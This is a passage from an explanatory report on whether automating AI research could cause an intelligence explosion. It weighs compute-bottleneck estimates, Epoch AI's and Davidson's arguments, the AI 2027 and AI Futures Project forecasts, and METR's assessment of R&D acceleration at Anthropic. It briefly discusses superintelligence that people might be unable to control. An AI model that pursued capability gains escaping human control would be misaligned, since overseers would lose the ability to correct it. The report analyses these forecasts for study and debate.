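A figure from manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They first worked out when software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the simple growth law. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight must be larger than β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still allows a temporary burst of the kind calculated above.

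Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper over the years relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises its costs will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(C/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

If companies use about 26% more compute per employee when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, σ is about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, one per company and year, on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from what it costs to rent chips.

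They ran the calculation in two ways. The first uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute and a compute bottleneck would not stop an explosion. The second assumes that researchers have to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. It therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

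The results differ because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the whole period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This looks like replacing researchers with something cheaper if compute is measured in chips, but like paying more for something indispensable if it is measured in large experiments.

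Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps to explain why that equation fits the data so closely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same since 2014, but nobody has shown that it did.

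The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate prices. It stays well above 1 if they leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind's data, and falls to 1.49 if they start in 2020. It falls to 0.89, slightly on the bottleneck side of 1, if they adjust the price of compute, although they describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

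### Davidson's replies, and what a sceptic can answer

Davidson accepts that compute could become a hard bottleneck, but thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. His first replies concern the economic estimates of ρ, which usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also give a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. That takes people years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

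The point about extrapolation is fair, but it applies equally to ρ = 0, which Forethought's simulation uses over the same range. The second reply assumes that AI researchers could find better ways of working without many experiments. They would have to test new methods on the same chips, so a shortage of compute might also slow the reorganisation.

Economic studies also count workers without considering how able they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That would already reach the maximum speed-up that ρ = −0.4 allows, without adding researchers or making them think faster. If the guess is roughly right, ρ must be higher. The survey was small, though, and no such company has existed to check the guess against.

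Davidson finds low caps implausible for a similar reason. After talking to AI researchers, he lists what abundant labour could do with a fixed amount of compute, such as running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, making every part of the code more efficient and coming up with much better ideas. Most of these have no good equivalent in a washing machine factory. He considers a cap below 10 implausible, which rules out any ρ below −0.3, and has some doubts about a cap below 30. He also says that a sceptic could simply accept a low cap. No experiment has yet settled the question.

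His reply about the compute that experiments need matters most, because it changes the mathematics. Better software reduces that compute. If an improved training method halves the compute that a model of a given ability requires, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments then grow together, so research effort doubles with each doubling of software, whatever the value of ρ. On Forethought's central values, returns would be 2.4, compared with 0.15 in the last row of the table above. Even if the compute per experiment halved only once for every two doublings of labour, returns would be at least 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

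A sceptic can answer that experiments need to be close to the frontier to be useful. Better software lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, but researchers then need to test their ideas on models that are as capable. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, software gains cancel out because they increase effective compute for experiments and for the largest training run by the same factor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho adds that some methods, such as training a model to reason, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

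Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. He also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. The record is less clear for individual companies, because a leading company that bought ever more compute could have kept its own number of such experiments steady, as Whitfill and Wu assume, while smaller organisations dropped out.

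His last reply is that several routes might lead to much better AI, including better training data and better tools around existing models, and that only one has to avoid the bottleneck. This is a reasonable argument that some route could start a speed-up, but Cunningham and colleagues describe how it could end in a short "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process infinitely efficient, the total compute needed would only halve. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of their potential, even perfect code would only double its speed.

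Davidson ends with a 10–40% probability that software alone will raise effective compute by at least five OOMs in under a year despite these bottlenecks. He thinks they are unlikely to block an explosion early on but could well stop it after a few OOMs, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar speeds until labour has grown by about five OOMs. However, the speeds already differ by a factor of three after three OOMs, before allowing for duplicated work, and labour's weight falls sooner than the speed does.

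### Disagreement within Epoch AI

Researchers at Epoch AI have made different forecasts. Epoch's earlier work found a software-only explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, with estimates of r both above and below 1. Erdil and Barnett then argued that effort is probably not the only input and that an explosion is unlikely by default. In February 2026, Ho reached a similar view for a different reason, but thought a very large explosion more plausible than they did.

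The bottleneck Ho proposes is the compute used in the final training run. Some software improvements help more in larger training runs, so part of what looks like software progress may come from scaling up a few old ideas. His main evidence is a set of experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times less to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues, modern Transformers would need over 20,000 times less at 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs in the analysis. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

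If researchers made a few such discoveries and larger training runs produced the rest of the progress, past data overstate researchers' contribution, and the estimate of r is too high. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, however many researchers work on them.

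Ho considers the question open. The largest experiments used 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. In the year before he wrote, AI abilities also improved without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. If data is the main driver, AI researchers might cause an intelligence explosion just by building better practice environments for AI systems. A reader on Epoch AI's Substack page doubted this, arguing that companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on such environments by the time AI research is automated, and that the easy gains will be gone.

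Ho's best guess is that software becomes about ten times as efficient each year, whereas many estimates of r assume three times. His figure would raise r several-fold and make an explosion more likely. Weighing this against the bottlenecks, he thinks an explosion less likely than he did before he studied the question, but still possible. He expects AI progress to speed up when AI systems take over research, and gives about a 15% probability to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

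That probability is within Davidson's range of 10–40%, even though Ho leans against an explosion and Davidson's article is a rebuttal of Epoch AI's argument. Davidson found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Epoch AI on the final answer. The larger disagreement is about the other cases. Erdil and Barnett expect less than one OOM if AI research resembles manufacturing, while Davidson expects the bottleneck after a few OOMs. Another reader of Ho's article noted that AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent very quickly, also assumes that compute limits experiments. Forecasters can therefore agree that there is a bottleneck and still expect a very large explosion.

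### Naam's essay and measurements of the current loop

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam, using more recent data, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the present loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden jump to superintelligence any time soon. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also thinks returns are diminishing more sharply than impressive figures about AI's work suggest, because real research is harder than the benchmarks. He allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

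Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model by economists at the Elasticity Institute, where all nine authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* work. In that paper, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

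- the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both roughly triple each year
- the gain on the index from more efficient software, which they put at about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7
- the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, which nobody has measured well

The third quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true value would be even lower.

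On these numbers, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two, compared with five to ten in Naam's essay. The same model would give his figure if AI had raised research productivity only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. The answer therefore depends on how much AI has raised productivity, which self-reports measure poorly. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 9% to rise, since later models have helped research much more per point than early ones did. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot exclude "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

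Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. A twofold speed-up contradicts the claim that AI makes no difference to research, but it is only weak evidence of how far the feedback loop can go. Even a ρ of −0.4 allows a pace about six times as fast, and a temporary doubling while chips are still becoming more plentiful is compatible with both a long explosion and a short one.

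## Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or so of full automation

Other forecasters expect the loop to go much further and faster than the researchers at Epoch AI do. The best-known of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and are far better than people at every intellectual task by December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the calculation behind this part of the scenario. Its median for the same transition is about a year, assuming that training compute does not grow.

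These forecasts measure an explosion by what AI systems can do at the end of it, rather than by orders of magnitude of effective compute. This avoids the question of how much ability a millionfold gain in efficiency would bring, but it requires forecasters to judge directly how hard each new ability is to reach.

### Four milestones and the gaps between them

The forecast begins before full automation, with a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. People would still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher would do all the research work, with the same 30-fold advantages in number and speed. This corresponds to full automation, but it is a higher bar than Forethought's ASARA because every copy is as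 good as the company's best researcher.

The third milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI with a lead of that size in every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI help, with a constant number of researchers and chips. They then estimated how many times faster software would improve with AI systems of each level doing the work. Dividing the human-only time by the speed-up gives the calendar time:

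| Milestone | Speed-up over people alone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, but these are not "years of progress" in Forethought's sense, because a fixed workforce makes less progress each year as ideas get harder to find.

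The calendar times add up to about ten months, but the median for the whole stretch is about 13 months because one slow gap can add far more time than a fast one can save. If superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first gap by judgement. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, so that the gap takes no time. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, which would take people about two years. They give a 30% chance that the new training needs much more compute, and a 30% chance that the missing skill is a scientific problem. They guess that each of the last two cases would take about five years, partly because game-playing AI overcame many similar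 barriers in the years between AlphaGo and EfficientZero, which learns from much less data.

### How 19 years become four months

To calculate the 19 years for the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at 2025 levels by the time an AI system matches the company's median researcher. They guess that people alone would need five more years to get from there to a superhuman researcher. Total research would therefore grow 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15.

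By definition, the gap from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher is twice as large. If each 1.5-fold increase in total research produces the same gain in ability, the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75. That takes another 18.75 years, rounded to 19.

At a constant speed-up of 25, AI systems would do 19 years of work in about nine months. At 250 they would need four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each equal step across the gap, which gives:

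(19/25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) = 0.30 years

The result is very sensitive to the guess of five years. If people needed ten years instead, total research would double on the way to a superhuman researcher and then have to double twice more, from 20 years to 80. The gap would take 60 human-only years, or about 11 calendar months. The 80% interval for the guess runs from 1 year to 25, and the same calculation gives a gap of two weeks at the low end and about six years at the high end.

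Nobody has crossed this gap, so there is no record to check the guess against. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence. They had also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second a full year, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast.

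### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast as a company does now, but that research would speed up only about fivefold, because experiments still take time to run. They reached the fivefold figure by multiplying several guesses. A company could move its chips to its most valuable project whenever that project needed them (1.5 to 3 times as fast), find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI system share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth.

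The same procedure gives a speed-up of 417 for superhuman researchers. They reject that figure as too high and admit that it also casts some doubt on the fivefold estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get their figure of 25 from two other methods. The first begins with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, which they estimate would cut the speed-up to about 7. Having thirty times as many researchers would triple that, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. They then roughly halve the result because the copies would be so alike, which leaves about 26. The second method uses a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies. They guessed that 30 copies of each employee, working 30 times as fast, would make overall AI progress about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland double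 this to get software progress alone and multiply by 2.5 again for the quality of the researchers.

The later speed-ups depend on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends expected a roughly sixfold gain from raising a whole company from the level of its median researcher to that of its best, with better taste accounting for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best person, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply 25 by 3.25², or about 10, to get 250. The final speed-up, 2,000, is a further guess along the same lines, lowered to allow for diminishing returns.

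### The objection about compute

Critics object that the human-only times are guesses, which Kokotajlo and Lifland accept. Critics also say the speed-ups ignore the shortage of compute for experiments. The speed-ups do allow for limited compute, but in a way that Erdil and Barnett would reject.

The step from 30 to 7 relies on an estimate that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work at 40% of their present pace. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was 60%, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because work at leading companies probably needs more compute. To get from a tenth to a thirtieth, they assumed that each further cut has the same proportional effect, which gives 26%, though they write 22%. Forethought's formula makes the same assumption. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute have equal weights, as in the manufacturing case, thirtyfold faster researchers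 would speed up progress only about threefold.

The survey is some evidence against a ρ of −0.4. At that value, researchers who lost nine tenths of their compute would keep only about a quarter of their pace, well below the median answer of 60%. But only six researchers answered, one of them said 20%, and none was describing large-scale training at a leading company.

For the rise from 25 to 2,000, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that better taste in choosing experiments gets around the bottleneck. An AI system that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times as fast with the same chips, even if the experiments ran no faster. They make the same point about Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not shorten it, choosing much better experiments could still more than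 double the rate of progress.

This argument depends on experiments being able to become much more informative. Erdil and Barnett expect AI systems to reach the limit of that improvement and then progress more slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that better research taste alone could make AI systems at least a thousand times as productive as the best people. They see no sign that ability levels off near the top of the human range, and think it unlikely that the best living researchers are at the limit. They are unsure how far beyond the human range the limit lies, since they can only extrapolate from human ability.

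If the speed-up were capped at 25, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years instead of half a year. But Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a cap of 1,000 would hardly change their story.

### A model built around research taste

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with a single simulation, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It runs from the present to superintelligence, with a company's compute growing along the way. The first milestone it predicts is an automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

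Once AI systems do all the coding, more of it helps less and less, because the company is short of compute for experiments. Research then speeds up mainly through better taste. The model assumes that taste improves with effective compute, doubling m times for each doubling of effective compute. If the number of chips and the amount of coding stay the same, the growth law becomes:

(dS/dt)/S = a S^(m−β)

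Here a is a constant and β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. Taste replaces the number of researchers, so the loop can accelerate without additional experiments if m exceeds β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It estimates m from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other tasks and how much more the best researchers learn per experiment than median ones. Nobody has directly measured how fast AI research taste improves.

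With Lifland's median values, taste improves too slowly to make successive doublings of the research speed-up faster. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30% less time. The doublings get shorter in 38% of all simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027. In the 62% where they don't get shorter, software progress driven by taste alone would peter out. Many of those runs still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing, but they take longer.

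In the model's median run, getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes about five years. The model gives a 26% chance that it takes less than one year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, with a median of two years, while Kokotajlo's median is a year and a half. Lifland's forecast is faster partly because he expects AI systems to speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, effects the model leaves out, so his median doesn't reflect software progress alone. He also expects companies with plentiful AI labour to move to research that needs less compute.

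Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of automation. He wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and that disputes about how to model them mattered more than the exact input values.

### Revisions during 2026

The first revisions suggested a slower takeoff. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in compute and staff. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had changed the simulation so that software improvements take effect only after a new model is trained. This made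 very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation time would suggest.

METR's report on Anthropic then led the group to revise its dates sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the report that AI assistance is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They kept the model but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both could happen that year only if the step between them took months. They also used a toy model by Davidson, which reaches superintelligence in about a year if software progress accelerates by itself.

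Discarding simulations in this way favours fast takeoffs, because the settings that make AI useful early in a simulation also tend to make it improve quickly later. In the December 2025 version, 35% of the runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027 were steeper than AI 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo was not sure that the link is real, since a later start would leave more chips available for the explosion. A model that gave the observation a probability of less than 4% may also have the wrong structure, which filtering would not fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

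### Christiano's and Patel's forecasts

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wrote *Takeoff speeds*, a standard argument for a slow transition, but has since moved to shorter forecasts. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He meant AI systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his reason, which is that automating AI development could rapidly raise both the quality and quantity of research labour.

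Christiano's figure covers both full automation arriving and an explosion following it. If the chance of full automation early enough in the year were 50%, his figure would imply about a two-in-three chance that an explosion quickly follows. That is far above the AI Futures model's unfiltered 26% for a takeoff of less than a year, though Christiano starts from full automation and the model starts from an automated coder.

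Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed him, had published his own forecast a few days earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He expects automated AI research to "compress so much progress into a single year" that AI matches the best experts in every field soon afterwards. He expects this by 2030 and thinks it plausible in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

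AI systems have made rapid progress on well-defined mathematical problems by persisting and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more than mathematics does, because companies mainly care whether a new training method works, not why. He cites a researcher's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already known. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a famous open problem without that ability.

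His argument is strongest for research with results that are easy to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, which a company can test and therefore train AI systems to do. The other is judging whether a gain on a measurable target makes the AI better at what people want, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, the variant reaches AI that beats top experts in June 2027. If the hard-to-check kind improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is assumed rather than measured, but the delay shows how much the fast forecasts depend on both kinds of taste improving at the same rate.

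Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil, a sceptic whose median for full automation of work is 2040, still gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, but expects superintelligence to follow quickly once one exists. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about when that researcher arrives, not about how fast progress is afterwards.

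### Where these forecasts fall in Forethought's distribution

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. The two forecasts start at nearly the same speed when compared for AI systems of similar ability. AI 2027's 25-fold speed-up includes a factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. Without that factor the speed-up is 10-fold, close to Davidson and Houlden's median of 8-fold for AI systems that match a company's average researcher.

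The two forecasts diverge afterwards. The guess of five human-only years implies an r of about 4, just above the top of Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 and far above its median of 1.2. The alternative guess of ten years implies about 2.3, which is within the range. Kokotajlo and Lifland also keep r constant between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher because they expect it would not fall much in so short a time, whereas Forethought lowers it with every doubling of software.

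Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their higher r to a difference in how they and Forethought measure progress. Forethought mostly looks at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute old algorithms would need to match a new model, which could be far more or even an impossible amount. They compare this to chess, where even billions of years of study would not bring Magnus Carlsen up to the level of the best programs. Forethought doubles its estimate of r to allow for such gains, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too little.

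The AI Futures Project's model has since moved towards Forethought's forecast. Its December 2025 version gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median, measured from the arrival of a superhuman coder. That is still nearly twice Forethought's 20%, but only the AI Futures figure includes speedups from new chips.

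## How much faster AI research becomes at the start

The initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software progress becomes when full automation arrives, determines the pace of progress throughout Forethought's simulation. With the other inputs at their medians, three years of progress take almost two and a half years at a speed-up of 2, a little over seven months at 8, and less than four months at 16. The total amount of progress is the same in all three cases. Nobody can measure the initial speed-up directly, because no company has yet automated all of its research. Forecasters have relied on surveys and simple formulas, and since 2026 they have also had measurements from Anthropic, which has automated part of its research.

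### Surveys and a formula

Five researchers answered a survey about what would happen to AI progress if a company had ASARA, with its 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. When the interviewers asked for the overall speed-up, the answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. When they asked about each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the geometric mean was 14. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so Forethought doubles these figures to get speed-ups of 10 and 28 for software alone. The second mean is almost three times the first, perhaps because people count some gains twice when they consider each source separately, or forget some when they give a single number.

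ASARA would also leave each researcher with much less compute for experiments. Forethought takes its second estimate, a 21-fold speedup, from the AI 2027 forecasters' survey on how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute. This equals the product of the first two steps in the AI 2027 calculation, a sevenfold gain from faster thinking and a threefold gain from greater numbers. If the forecasters had used the survey's median answer instead of a lower one, these steps would have given about 42.

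The economic model behind the simulation gives a third estimate. It gives labour and compute equal weight, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Thirty times as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which reduces the gain to 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it contributes 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the extra researchers and faster thinking make software progress about 15 times as fast.

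This result depends on treating speed and numbers differently. Once the explosion is under way, the simulation applies the allowance for duplication to all additional labour. Applying it to ASARA's whole 900-fold gain as well would give a speed-up of 900^0.3, or 7.7. If the weight on labour is a third instead of a half, the original calculation gives 6.

Forethought also mentions the reverse thought experiment, in which an AI company has 30 times fewer researchers and each of them thinks 30 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this to make progress far slower has some reason to expect ASARA to make it far faster. But the inference is weak if labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other. With the ρ of −0.4 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, and equal weights on labour and compute, cutting labour 900-fold would make progress nearly 190 times slower, while raising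 it 900-fold would make progress only about 5 times faster.

### Easy gains that earlier systems take first

Forethought's four main estimates of the initial speed-up are 10, 15, 21 and 28 times, but it chose a lower median of 8 because it expects weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easiest improvements. The same amount of labour would then produce less progress.

The growth law gives a rough idea of how much less. With Forethought's central β of 0.25, each doubling of software reduces the pace of progress from a given research effort by about 16%. Four doublings, or about a year of software progress at the recent rate, cut it in half. If weaker AI systems had brought forward one year of software progress before full automation, the economic model's 15 would fall to 7.6, close to the median Forethought chose.

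The speed-up of 8 after full automation is relative to the pace of progress in 2020–2024, so the change during the final month before full automation could be much smaller. If partial automation had already tripled the pace of software progress, reaching 8 would require a further increase of less than threefold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their first detailed look at how much partial automation was speeding up a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,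 but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

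When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

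Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which forecasters would need to estimate how far the feedback loop could go. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

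*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller gap between public and private accounts. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

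The finding surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, about six weeks before METR published its assessment.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are redacted. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

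Benchmark scores can accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People can invent such a method without much help from AI, and a single new method can raise scores quickly for a while.

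Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

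software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

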